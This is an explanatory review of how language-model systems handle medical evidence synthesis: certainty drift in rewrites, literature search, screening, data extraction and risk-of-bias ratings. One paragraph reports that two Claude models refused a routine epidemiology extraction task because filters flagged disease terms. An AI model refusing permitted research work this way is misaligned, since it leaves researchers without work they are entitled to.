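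The second set tested whether the formula would transfer. The grades came from different rating schemes, so Tayebi Arasteh fitted the formula on two schemes and tested it on a third. The AUROC fell to 52.0, no better than chance, whereas a formula that measured the strength of evidence should have worked on all the schemes. When he held out whole medical topics instead, the median AUROC was 58.0, but individual topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores came from topics where a grade coincided with a single source, so the formula could separate the grades by the source's style.

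Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the grade signal is separate from any signal for whether a claim is true, but the evidence for this is weak. In the balanced set of claims he built for this comparison, nearly all the "low" claims came from one database and the "high" claims from others. The formula separated the two grades almost perfectly, probably by detecting the source, and there is no reason to expect a claim's source to indicate whether it is true.

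### What counted as the correct grade

The labels in this study deserve as much attention as the models. Tayebi Arasteh converted four sources to one four-level scale:

| Source | Graded claims | How he set the grade |
|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | A is high, B moderate, C low, and D or I very low |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Strong evidence is high, sufficient evidence moderate, insufficient evidence low |
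| Medical practices that a trial later overturned | 395 | The grade each practice seemed to have before the trial, nearly always high |
| Trialstreamer, an automated database of randomised trials | 19,870 | The top, middle and bottom bands of a risk-of-bias score are moderate, low and very low |

More than 96 percent of the grades come from Trialstreamer. No panel assigned these grades, and each one ranks a single trial against the others in the database rather than rating a body of evidence. A claim from such a trial might be that a certain exercise programme reduced back pain. Even a specialist who saw only that claim would have to guess whether the trial fell in the middle or the bottom band.

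About three-quarters of the "high" grades belong to practices that trials have since overturned. A model that knows about the later trial has good reason to rate the evidence as weak, but the scoring counts that answer as wrong.

The conversion also mixes scales. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a D when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit, and an I when the evidence is insufficient to say. The conversion turns both into "very low", so solid evidence against a service counts the same as a lack of evidence. A finding of insufficient evidence also becomes "very low" if it comes from this task force but "low" if it comes from the other. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the conversion involves judgment and could change the results.

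The accuracy gap of about 25 points between the formula and the models' own answers is also less striking because nearly half of the test claims were "low". A program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5 percent, slightly more than the formula's median of 47. The formula could learn from its training claims that "low" was the most common grade, but the models' eight examples couldn't show this because they included two of each grade. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it measures whether stronger claims get higher grades. The formula's median correlation with the true grades was 0.34, compared with −0.03 for the models' stated grades without examples and 0.08 with them.

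So the models' stated grades contained almost no information about these labels. The study can't show that models fail to report grades that experts have published, because only the 346 task force findings have a current published grade, and a system with web access could look those up. The study also covers no frontier models. All 22 models are open-weight and ran on local hardware, and the largest general one is Llama 3.3 70B. Tayebi Arasteh adds that better prompts, or a little training on the task, might narrow the gap.

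### Keeping the certainty of the source

A system can find the right review and still lose the review's evidence grade when it writes the answer. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text they only have to rephrase. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

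The team used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each rewrite with its original and chose the more certain one, without being told which was which. It compared each pair twice, once in each order.

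People often disagree about such comparisons, so the researchers checked GPT-5.4 mini's judgments of other models by having 129 people judge a sample of 240 pairs. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average individual's ratings.

| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
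| Rewriting a scientific finding as news | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrasing a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Rewriting a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

These figures count a slight shift the same as a large one, so they exaggerate the practical damage. The direction of the shifts is more worrying, because most of the models raised the certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

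By the same measure, 23.9 percent of the news versions of these findings written by journalists also differed in certainty from the original. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had other aims and more context.

Larger models did not reliably do better. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7 percent of rewrites, compared with 74.8 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4, at 46.1 percent, did no better than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, at 44.3 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four models.

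Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40 percent after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. Scientific findings changed mostly in the first round. Repeated rewriting is a risk for systems that summarise a search result, draft an answer from the summary and then shorten the draft, since each stage could drop a "may".

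Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty only partly helped. On the news task, the average share of rewrites that differed from their source fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. With the instruction about certainty, the models raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the bias nearly disappeared.

The sentences in this study contained ordinary hedges. A formal label such as "low certainty" may survive rewriting better because it is a fixed, easily recognised phrase. A cautious designer would still have ordinary software copy the graded claim and its label from a stored record, so that the language model cannot alter them. The model's own text would need a separate check, because a sentence such as "this drug prevents migraine (low certainty)" includes the label but still states the effect as fact.

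The certainty of a source should also affect how far a model relies on it. In *Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?*, Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models adjusted their answers appropriately to the certainty expressed in a retrieved text. The models misinterpreted expressions of certainty, relied too heavily on complex texts and had difficulty recalling their prior knowledge after reading an uncertain text. The researchers cut these errors by 25 percent on average, without retraining the models, by reminding them of their prior knowledge, recalibrating the stated certainty and simplifying the text.

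A model should draw on prior knowledge when a user wants to know whether a claim is true, but doing so can do harm when the user wants to know how reviewers graded the evidence. For the new migraine drug with five successful sister drugs, the model should still report the reviewers' grade of "very low". It can mention the sister drugs in a separate sentence, with their own source, so that the reader can tell the reviewers' grade from the model's reasoning.

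## Finding studies, screening them and extracting their data

When nobody has published a current review of a question, a system has no grade to look up and must search for studies, screen them and extract their data itself. Losses at these steps compound. If a search finds 62 percent of the eligible studies and screening keeps 96.7 percent of those, the review includes only 60 percent of the eligible studies. The screening figure doesn't reflect the studies that the search missed, because researchers calculate it only from the records that the search found.

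### Searching

Reviewers traditionally search databases with Boolean queries, which combine terms with AND and OR. A query about coffee and stroke would return records that contain at least one word from a list of coffee terms and at least one from a list of stroke terms. Language models can write these queries, but not dependably. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested a series of prompts on 81 medical reviews from 2012 to 2016. The resulting searches found 62 percent of the reviews' studies on average, with 35 searches finding every study and 18 finding none. In a later round of results, 62 searches found every study and 3 found none. Even 3 failures in 81 are a problem for an automatic system, because it could report to the user that no evidence exists.

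Semantic search uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. The World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind* compares this with a search by catalogue labels in ImpactAI, the bank's tool for finding trials of development programmes. Across 29 systematic reviews, the label search found 45 percent of the reviewers' trials on average, semantic search found 85 percent, and the two together found 88 percent. Label search fails when the catalogue lacks the right label. For example, a user asked what helps households recover from natural disasters, but the catalogue had a label for "drought" and none for natural disasters. The test counted only trials already in ImpactAI's database, so a live system would also miss trials outside it.

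ImpactAI reached 85 percent by having a language model check the 2,500 results closest to each question, which took a median of 77 seconds. An ordinary chatbot with search reads only the few passages that look closest.

Elicit is a commercial research tool that falls between a chatbot and a full review. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested it in February and March 2025 on four recent reviews, about vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them using criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review. On average, this process found 39.5 percent of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5 percent for the original searches.

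The four original reviews included 195 publications, and Elicit missed 125 of them. It never retrieved 91, and it retrieved the other 34 but rejected them. Gaps in its database explain only a few of the losses, since 76 of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searches. Most of the losses occurred when Elicit narrowed more than 100 million papers to 500. Some of the later rejections were arbitrary. One study of breast reconstruction met every criterion but was rejected because it scored 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8.

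Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed, so Lau and Golder recommend it as a supplement. They report that 41.8 percent of Elicit's results were eligible, compared with 7.55 percent for the original searches, but this comparison overstates Elicit's advantage because only Elicit's results had already been screened.

Elicit has changed since then. In the company's own test from August 2026, Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3 percent of the relevant papers on a biomedical benchmark, compared with 40.3 percent for the best of four web search services (Prasad, 2026, *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*). Even 60.3 percent is far below what a review needs. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* describes the product as automating screening and data extraction while only "partially supporting search".

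"Deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and write a report, have done worse. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 20.9 percent of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. In a retest, the best of three newer agents found 25.1 percent. Experts cite papers for many reasons, so this benchmark is a harder test than a search for eligible studies.

Results also change from one run to the next. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four AI tools with a librarian's search over 16 runs. Plain-language questions produced results that overlapped little with the librarian's. Boolean queries helped, but repeated runs still returned different sets of papers. Two people who asked the same question could therefore get grades based on different studies. Margaret Foster, a librarian at Texas A&M University, told The New Republic (*How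 AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*) that AI gives a "false sense that everything has been searched". A system can reduce that risk by combining both kinds of search and storing its queries and results for others to inspect.

### Screening

Screening usually has two rounds. The model reads each title and abstract and rejects the records that are clearly ineligible, then reads the full text of the rest. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes the prompts in AgentSLR, a system that researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere built to test models on reviews of dangerous pathogens. Each prompt has five parts:

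1. The aims of the review.
2. The rules for including and excluding studies.
3. An instruction to reason step by step.
4. The abstract.
5. A fixed format for the answer.

For the question about coffee, the rules might admit studies of adults with high blood pressure that report strokes at two or more levels of coffee drinking. They should also cover unclear cases. For example, if an abstract does not mention blood pressure, the model should keep the record because the full text may mention it. Elicit rejected several eligible vaping reviews for "uncertainty regarding specific age range", the kind of mistake such a rule would prevent.

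AgentSLR applies stricter rules when it screens full texts. It keeps only papers with numbers it can extract, such as incubation periods, and excludes literature reviews and case studies of fewer than ten infected people.

The same approach can give quite different results with different models. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three older models on the abstracts of five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90 percent of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77 and 89 percent. Qwen also saved the most work, so a buyer who compared only hours saved would have chosen the model that missed the most eligible studies.

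### otto-SR and human reviewers

The best published results come from otto-SR. Its lead authors are Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto; Rohit Arora of Harvard Medical School; and Paul Cento, an independent researcher. Cao had earlier helped to develop reusable screening prompts. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a promotional page for the June 2025 version of otto-SR, describes a process in which a user uploads the records from a search, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers into structured text, GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and then full texts, and o3-mini-high extracts the data.

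The newest version of the paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compares the system with graduate-level researchers:

| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test used 32,357 records from five reviews and treated the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as correct. If otto-SR kept an eligible study that the reviewers had overlooked, this counted as a false alarm, so otto-SR's true specificity may be higher than 97.9 percent. Eligible studies that both missed did not count as errors, so its true sensitivity may be lower than 96.7 percent.

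For extraction, the team used 4,495 data points from 495 studies. It set the correct values by blinded adjudication, in which the judges do not know whose answer they are judging, rather than assuming the original reviews' figures were right. This makes the extraction result the more reliable of the two.

The human reviewers had not written the original reviews, and the people who had may have known their subjects better. The result therefore supports the claim that otto-SR beats trained researchers on these tasks, but is weaker evidence that it beats experienced specialists. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, reports that the tool had not been released to the public as of 2026, so outsiders can't readily check either claim.

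### What the rates mean for 10,000 records

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. The published rates would give these results:

| | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept | 97 | 82 |
| Eligible studies missed | 3 | 18 |
| False alarms | 208 | 188 |
| Share of kept records that are eligible | 32% | 30% |

The system finds 15 more studies than the people do, but it also raises 20 more false alarms. AgentSLR's developers estimate that a person needs four minutes to screen a full text. At that speed, the 20 extra false alarms take 80 minutes to remove, and all 208 take about 14 hours. Somebody would have to go through 9,695 rejected records to recover the 3 missed studies. Hardly anyone will do that, so missed studies are usually not recovered.

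False alarms do little harm only if somebody checks them, though. In both columns, about two-thirds of the kept records are ineligible. The rates measure agreement with decisions made after full-text screening, so no later screening round would catch these records. A fully automatic system would pass 208 ineligible studies to its meta-analysis, or fewer if the original reviewers wrongly rejected some of them.

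### Extracting the data

A system can extract data only from papers whose full text it can access. AgentSLR's developers could match openly available full texts to only 27 percent of the records that human experts had screened. *PARIS* (2026), a system that divides reviewing among several AI agents, had the full text of 24 percent of the papers included in one of its test reviews. It also lost two accepted records when one agent consolidated the others' work. Ordinary software could catch such losses by counting records before and after each step.

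Extraction itself resembles filling in a form. AgentSLR first marks whether a paper contains a given type of data, such as a case-fatality ratio (the share of people diagnosed with a disease who die of it). It then fills in fixed fields for the value, its range of uncertainty and the people it describes. A paper may report several ratios for different ages and places, so the developers matched each of the model's records to the most similar human record before scoring the fields. They report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's output that is right) with sensitivity:

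F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

If experts recorded two outbreaks in a paper and a model recorded those two plus three others, the model's precision would be 0.4, its sensitivity 1, and its F1 score 0.57.

AgentSLR's developers tested GPT-5.2 and four open-weight models. The models' average F1 scores were between 0.72 and 0.80 for identifying whether a paper contained a type of data. For filling in the fields, no model averaged above 0.67, and none reached 0.60 on epidemiological parameters such as fatality ratios. These scores are not directly comparable with otto-SR's 93.1 percent, because the measures differ. AgentSLR's models had to work out how many estimates each paper contained and which group each one described, and F1 penalises extra records as well as wrong values.

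Six epidemiologists then examined the output of one model, gpt-oss-120b. They judged 77 to 83 percent of the completed fields accurate, depending on the type of data. The model was worse at choosing what to extract. Of the items it flagged, only 66 percent of the parameters and 40 percent of the transmission models (equations for how a disease spreads) were relevant.

The epidemiologists also reported recurring faults: the model made little use of a paper's structure, struggled with fields that required an understanding of the whole paper, and confused new findings with earlier results that the paper cited. If a system extracts a cited result as new, the meta-analysis counts the same patients twice. Its confidence interval becomes too narrow, and raters may see no reason to lower the grade for imprecision.

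Even a system that extracts each data point with high accuracy will make at least one error in many studies. The otto-SR test had about nine data points per study. If errors were independent, a system that got 93.1 percent of points right would get all nine right for only 53 percent of studies. Errors probably cluster in badly reported papers, so the true share of studies without errors should be higher. But someone still needs to check the values that most affect the result.

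AgentSLR's developers could not test Claude Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, because the models refused the task. They blame content filters that treat epidemiological terms as signs of dangerous intent. A system with such a filter could not grade the evidence on Ebola treatments.

### Whole reviews in days or hours

The otto-SR team also used the system to reproduce and update a full issue of Cochrane reviews (12 reviews, 146,276 records). In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao says this took two days and represented about 12 work-years of traditional reviewing. The newest version of the paper omits both figures and the abstract's phrase "superhuman performance".

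The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, because the team was also updating those reviews. The system wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the reviews) from 0 to 0.25, so at least one review lost a study. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

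Two human reviewers checked every discrepancy, and the team ran its meta-analyses on the checked data. The two-day figure probably excludes the time this took. Justin Clark of Bond University told *Nature* that the first version handled only two of a review's big tasks, and did not design the review, search for studies, analyse the data or write up the results (Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). The team has since added risk-of-bias ratings.

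An earlier abstract, *AgentSLR*, covers nine pathogens that the World Health Organization considers a priority. It reports "performance comparable to human researchers" and a cut in reviewing time from about seven weeks to 20 hours. The newer paper tests screening on seven pathogens and extraction on four, and concludes that the models are not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised in epidemiology.

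The developers estimate that people would need 385 hours per pathogen to do the same work, or 48 eight-hour working days. That is about seven weeks without days off, or nearly ten with weekends off. The advertised 58-fold speed-up counts each working day as a full 24 hours, because the machine runs all night. Comparing only hours worked, the system is 19 times as fast, not including the time people need to check its output.

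Spending more did not improve the results. A run with GPT-5.2 cost about $1,348 per pathogen and had an average F1 of 0.69, while one with gpt-oss-120b cost about $14 and had an average F1 of 0.70.

### Where to keep a person

People can write the eligibility rules, screen the abstracts, settle hard cases or check what the model has extracted. AgentSLR's developers measured the value of the second option by running gpt-oss-120b in three ways:

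| Who screens | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| AI reads abstracts, then full texts | 81% |
| People read abstracts, then AI reads full texts | 92% |
| AI reads every full text | 89% |

The 92 percent is a best case. The test treated the same experts' final decisions as the correct answers, and those decisions included only studies whose abstracts the experts had already accepted. Their abstract screening therefore could not miss an eligible study in this test. New human screeners would miss some, and those in the otto-SR test missed 18 percent of eligible studies over the whole screening process.

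Skipping the abstracts looks like the better choice for a system that has to work alone, because it recovered most of the loss without any human effort. However, it more than doubled the screening time, to about 9.6 hours, raised the cost of converting papers to text from $37 to $303, and produced more false positives.

*Beyond human gold standards* tested another way to divide the work between models and people, using 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. Several small models answered each question, and the system withheld a decision unless enough of them agreed. People could then concentrate on the withheld cases. When at least four models contradicted the human answer, the researchers checked it again and corrected the human mistakes they found in the answer key.

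Developers should test any such arrangement on reviews that they did not use to build it. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which uses data from the same experts as AgentSLR, acknowledges that it refined its screening prompts using scores from the records it was later evaluated on, so its gains may not carry over to new reviews. Reviewers face the same problem with a finished product, and the RAISE guidance from Cochrane and three similar organisations tells them to test a tool before relying on it.

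### When a missed study changes the grade

Most missed studies would not change a grade. Whether one does depends on its size, its result, and how close the existing evidence is to the threshold in the claim. In the steroid example, the pooled result was 29 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients (6 to 52). To add another trial, reviewers can weight each result by its precision:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (standard error of yᵢ)²

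Here yᵢ is the effect in each trial, or in this case the effect in the existing pool and in the new trial. The table shows whether raters would lower the grade for imprecision when three invented trials are added one at a time. Negative numbers mean extra deaths.

| Missed trial: deaths prevented per 1,000 | New pooled result | Claim: "saves some lives" | Claim: "saves at least 10 per 1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
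| None | 29 (6 to 52) | Keep | Lower |
| Small, no effect: 0 (−100 to 100) | 28 (5 to 50) | Keep | Lower |
| Large, no effect: 0 (−25 to 25) | 16 (−1 to 33) | Lower | Lower |
| Large, same effect: 29 (4 to 54) | 29 (12 to 46) | Keep | Keep |

Adding the small trial changes neither grade. Adding the large trial that found no effect makes the interval include zero, so the weaker claim loses its support. Adding the large trial that agrees with the others gives the stronger claim enough support, so missing it would leave the grade too low. Missing a study can therefore make evidence look stronger or weaker than it is.

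If one of the 100 eligible studies in the earlier example were decisive, and all were equally easy to find, otto-SR would miss it about 3 percent of the time and the human reviewers about 18 percent. In practice, some studies are harder to find, which may bias the result. Abstracts have room for only a few findings, so a coffee trial that measured strokes and found no difference may report them only in a table, while a trial that found a large difference will report it in the abstract. Abstract screening would then miss the first trial and keep the second, much as unfavourable antidepressant trials went missing from journals.

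Before it gives a grade, a system can use the same formula to calculate how large a missed trial that found no effect would have to be to change the grade. If a modest trial would be enough, the system should search again, read full texts instead of abstracts, or ask a librarian.

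## Judging the risk of bias in each study

After extracting a trial's results, reviewers judge whether flaws in the trial could have distorted them. Risk of bias is one of GRADE's five reasons to rate evidence down, so errors at this step directly affect the grade. For randomised trials, Cochrane recommends RoB 2, a tool from 2019, but many reviewers still use the older version, RoB 1.

### How RoB 2 works

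Reviewers apply RoB 2 to one result at a time, since a flaw that distorts one outcome may leave another untouched. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe five domains in which bias can arise:

1. Randomisation: whether chance decided who got which treatment, and whether staff could foresee the next assignment.
2. Deviations from the intended treatment: whether the trial itself led patients or staff to depart from the plan, and whether the researchers analysed patients in the groups they were assigned to.
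3. Missing data: whether enough results are missing, and for such reasons, that the answer could change.
4. Measurement: whether the people judging the outcome knew who had received what, and whether that could have swayed them.
5. Selective reporting: whether the researchers picked this result from several because of what it showed.

For each domain, reviewers answer a few signalling questions, most of them factual, with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A fixed rule turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is the worst of the five domain ratings, except that reviewers may rate a study as high risk overall if several domains are rated "some concerns". They may override any rating the rule produces, as long as they explain why.

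Whether a missing detail counts against a trial depends on the question. If the question is about signs of a problem, "no information" means that there is no sign of one, but if it is about something every trial should report, such as how many patients dropped out, the omission is itself a concern. Reviewers can also infer missing details. The tool's full manual, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a large trial by an experienced unit, published in a journal with a strict word limit. If the paper doesn't describe how the unit generated its random sequence, reviewers may still answer "probably yes" when asked whether the sequence was random.

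### One trial, step by step

Suppose researchers test the herbal migraine extract again, this time in 200 adults who get either the extract or their usual care, with no placebo. The researchers report that a computer generated the random sequence, but not how they hid upcoming assignments from the staff who enrolled patients. The two groups looked similar at the start. Patients counted their migraine days in a diary, and 194 returned it. The researchers had registered their outcome and analysis before they saw any data, and they kept everyone in the assigned group.

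| Domain | Main answers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Random sequence: yes. Assignments hidden: no information. Suspicious differences between groups: no | Some concerns |
| Deviations | Patients and staff knew the treatment: yes. Departures caused by the trial: probably no. Suitable analysis: yes | Low |
| Missing data | Results for nearly all patients: yes | Low |
| Measurement | People judging the outcome knew the treatment: yes, since patients kept their own diaries. This probably influenced them: probably yes | High |
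| Selective reporting | Analysis followed a plan fixed in advance: yes. Result picked from several: no | Low |

The overall rating is high risk because one domain is high risk. If the trial had also measured liver damage with a blood test, analyzed by laboratory staff who didn't know who took the extract, that result would get a rating of low risk for measurement and "some concerns" overall.

Another careful reviewer could understand the paper correctly and still rate the diary result differently. If she thinks people count migraine days fairly reliably whatever they hope for, she answers "probably no" to whether knowledge of the treatment influenced their counts. The rule then gives "some concerns" for measurement, and the overall rating drops from high risk to some concerns.

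### How often models agree with reviewers

In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) ran one of the early tests of a language model on RoB 2. They gave Claude 2 the text of 100 trials and compared its ratings with those in Cochrane reviews. The overall ratings matched for 41 percent of the trials, with a kappa of 0.22. Using Claude 3 instead made no substantial difference.

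Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models in the spring of 2025, following a preregistered plan. They used 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated with RoB 1 and 100 rated with RoB 2 in meta-analyses from leading medical journals. On RoB 1, the models' agreement with the human ratings (kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 across the tool's seven domains. On RoB 2, kappa for the overall rating ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. Trained people don't do much better on RoB 2, typically reaching 0.15 to 0.20 with one another.

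The rates in the paper imply that human reviewers had rated 20 of the RoB 2 trials as high risk:

| Model | High-risk trials caught, out of 20 | Other trials called high risk, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 11 | 18 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 10 | 16 |
| Grok 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

Even the best of the four missed nearly half of the high-risk trials, and the reviewers had given a lower risk rating to most of the trials it flagged.

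Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, also tested ChatGPT o3. They took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses and formed a panel of three people, who rated the trials with RoB 2 without seeing the original ratings. This gave them two sets of human ratings to compare with the model's:

| Pair | Same overall rating | Kappa |
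|---|---|---|
| Panel and original review authors | 54% | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT o3 and original review authors | 36% | 0.14 |

People agreed with one another more than the model agreed with either group, though not by a wide margin. The panel rated 11 trials high risk. The model rated 5 of those trials high risk, along with 12 others.

### Where models go wrong

In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT o3 performed worst at judging deviations from the intended treatment. Its kappa was 0.03 with the panel and −0.10 with the original authors, about the level expected by chance. The panel rated four trials high risk and the model rated three, but they had no trial in common. This domain is hard because reviewers have to decide whether patients or staff departed from the plan because they were in a trial, and papers do not always report the reason.

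Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, ran OpenAI's o3-mini-high twice on 29 trials from Cochrane reviews, counting "some concerns" and "high risk" as one category. The model was least accurate in a different domain, randomisation, at 62 percent. It also missed four of the seven trials that the Cochrane reviewers had flagged for deviations. Claude 2 had its lowest kappa, 0.10, on selective reporting.

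To judge selective reporting, reviewers often have to compare the paper with the trial's protocol. The models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve public protocols, even when prompted to and after correctly identifying the registration numbers. But better retrieval might not have helped much. When the researchers filled in the human ratings for selective reporting wherever the protocol was missing, ChatGPT o3's kappa for the overall rating stayed at about 0.05.

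Most errors seem to come from judgment. Lai and colleagues compared the model's reasons with the Cochrane reviewers' evidence for all 74 ratings that differed. In 55 cases, the model found the same facts as the reviewers but drew a different conclusion. In the other 19, the model and the reviewers took different facts from the paper.

In an example from *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), one paper said that a psychologist had generated the allocation sequence with Excel's random number function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted that sentence but answered "no information" when asked whether the sequence was random.

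Huang and colleagues tested the model on 40 trials and compared its judgments with those three reviewers had agreed on by discussion. The model answered 83 percent of the signalling questions correctly but got an average of 74 percent of the domain ratings right. The researchers then applied RoB 2's own rule to the model's answers instead of using its domain ratings. Accuracy rose from 76 to 85 percent in the measurement domain. In the deviations domain, it rose from 55 to 95 percent among the 20 trials that the reviewers assessed for the effect of taking a treatment rather than being assigned to it.

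The jump to 95 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk. A program that always answered "high" would also have scored 95 percent. The rule is fixed, so ordinary software can apply it, and developers need the language model only to answer the signalling questions, with a quotation for each.

A person can then check the answers, but people overlook errors too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained Google's small Gemma 2 model on 4,321 published RoB 1 judgments. Its accuracy on 161 new judgments from 24 trials was between 52 and 60 percent before this training and about 74 percent after it. Two clinicians each worked through all 161 judgments, choosing the passages for the model to read and correcting its output. Neither changed a right answer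 to a wrong one, but both left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. One fixed 13 of 42 errors, and the other fixed 18 of 43.

### Too strict or too lenient

ChatGPT-4o, an older model, tended to rate trials too favourably. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave it the methods sections of 75 trials and compared its overall RoB 1 ratings with those in Cochrane reviews. The ratings matched for 51 percent of the trials (kappa 0.22). Of the 37 ratings that differed, 30 were too favourable, including 12 that rated a trial low risk when the reviewers had rated it high risk. This may be partly because the model was given only the methods sections, while papers usually report dropouts in the results. But the same model's ratings were also too favourable in a separate test on 100 trials, with RoB 2, which Descamps,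 Resche‐Rigon and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments*.

Most of the models tested later tend to judge trials too strictly. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT o3 rated 34 percent of trials high risk, compared with 22 percent for the panel and 12 percent for the original authors. In the test by Lai and colleagues, 48 of the 74 errors were overly strict ratings.

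Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, found the same tendency outside randomised trials. They gave GPT-5-mini passages from 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and asked it to rate the studies in eight domains of a different tool. The model was stricter than the human consensus in 33 percent of its ratings and more lenient in 3 percent. Gemini 3 gave similar results.

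An overly strict model makes sound research look weak in a graded answer. If it moves many trials from "low risk" to "some concerns", raters may lower the certainty by a level for flaws that a human reviewer would consider trivial. If a model is consistently too strict, developers could measure the difference on trials that people have already rated and adjust its threshold. That would not be enough for ChatGPT o3, because it disagreed with the panel about which trials were at high risk, missing 6 of the panel's 11 and flagging 12 others.

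Later models do not clearly agree with reviewers more closely than earlier ones. On RoB 2, Claude 2 had a kappa of 0.22 in early 2024, and ChatGPT o3 had kappas of 0.06, 0.14 and 0.23 in three comparisons a year later. DeepSeek v3, which does not reason at length before it answers, did at least as well as o3. But the newest models tested are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3, and the strongest systems of late 2026 have not been covered.

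### What a single figure can hide

Most trials in a review tend to get the same rating, so a model may often match the human ratings without being good at judging bias. The table compares several models with a program that gives every trial the most common human rating without reading it.

| Test | Ratings the model matched | Ratings the program would match |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | 51% | 71% |
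| Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT o3 against the panel | 46% | 48% |
| Lai and colleagues, o3-mini-high | 73–76% | 79% |
| Adam and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 65% | 92% |
| Li and colleagues, trained Gemma 2 | 73–74% | 68% |

Only the model trained for the task beat the program. The other models were still more useful, because the program can't tell a sound trial from a flawed one, so its kappa is 0.

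Kappa has its own difficulty when one rating is rare. Suppose two raters each call 10 of 100 trials high risk, and only 2 trials are on both lists:

| | Rater B: high risk | Rater B: not high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: high risk | 2 | 8 |
| Rater A: not high risk | 8 | 82 |

They agree on 84 trials. If each had picked 10 trials at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is low:

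κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

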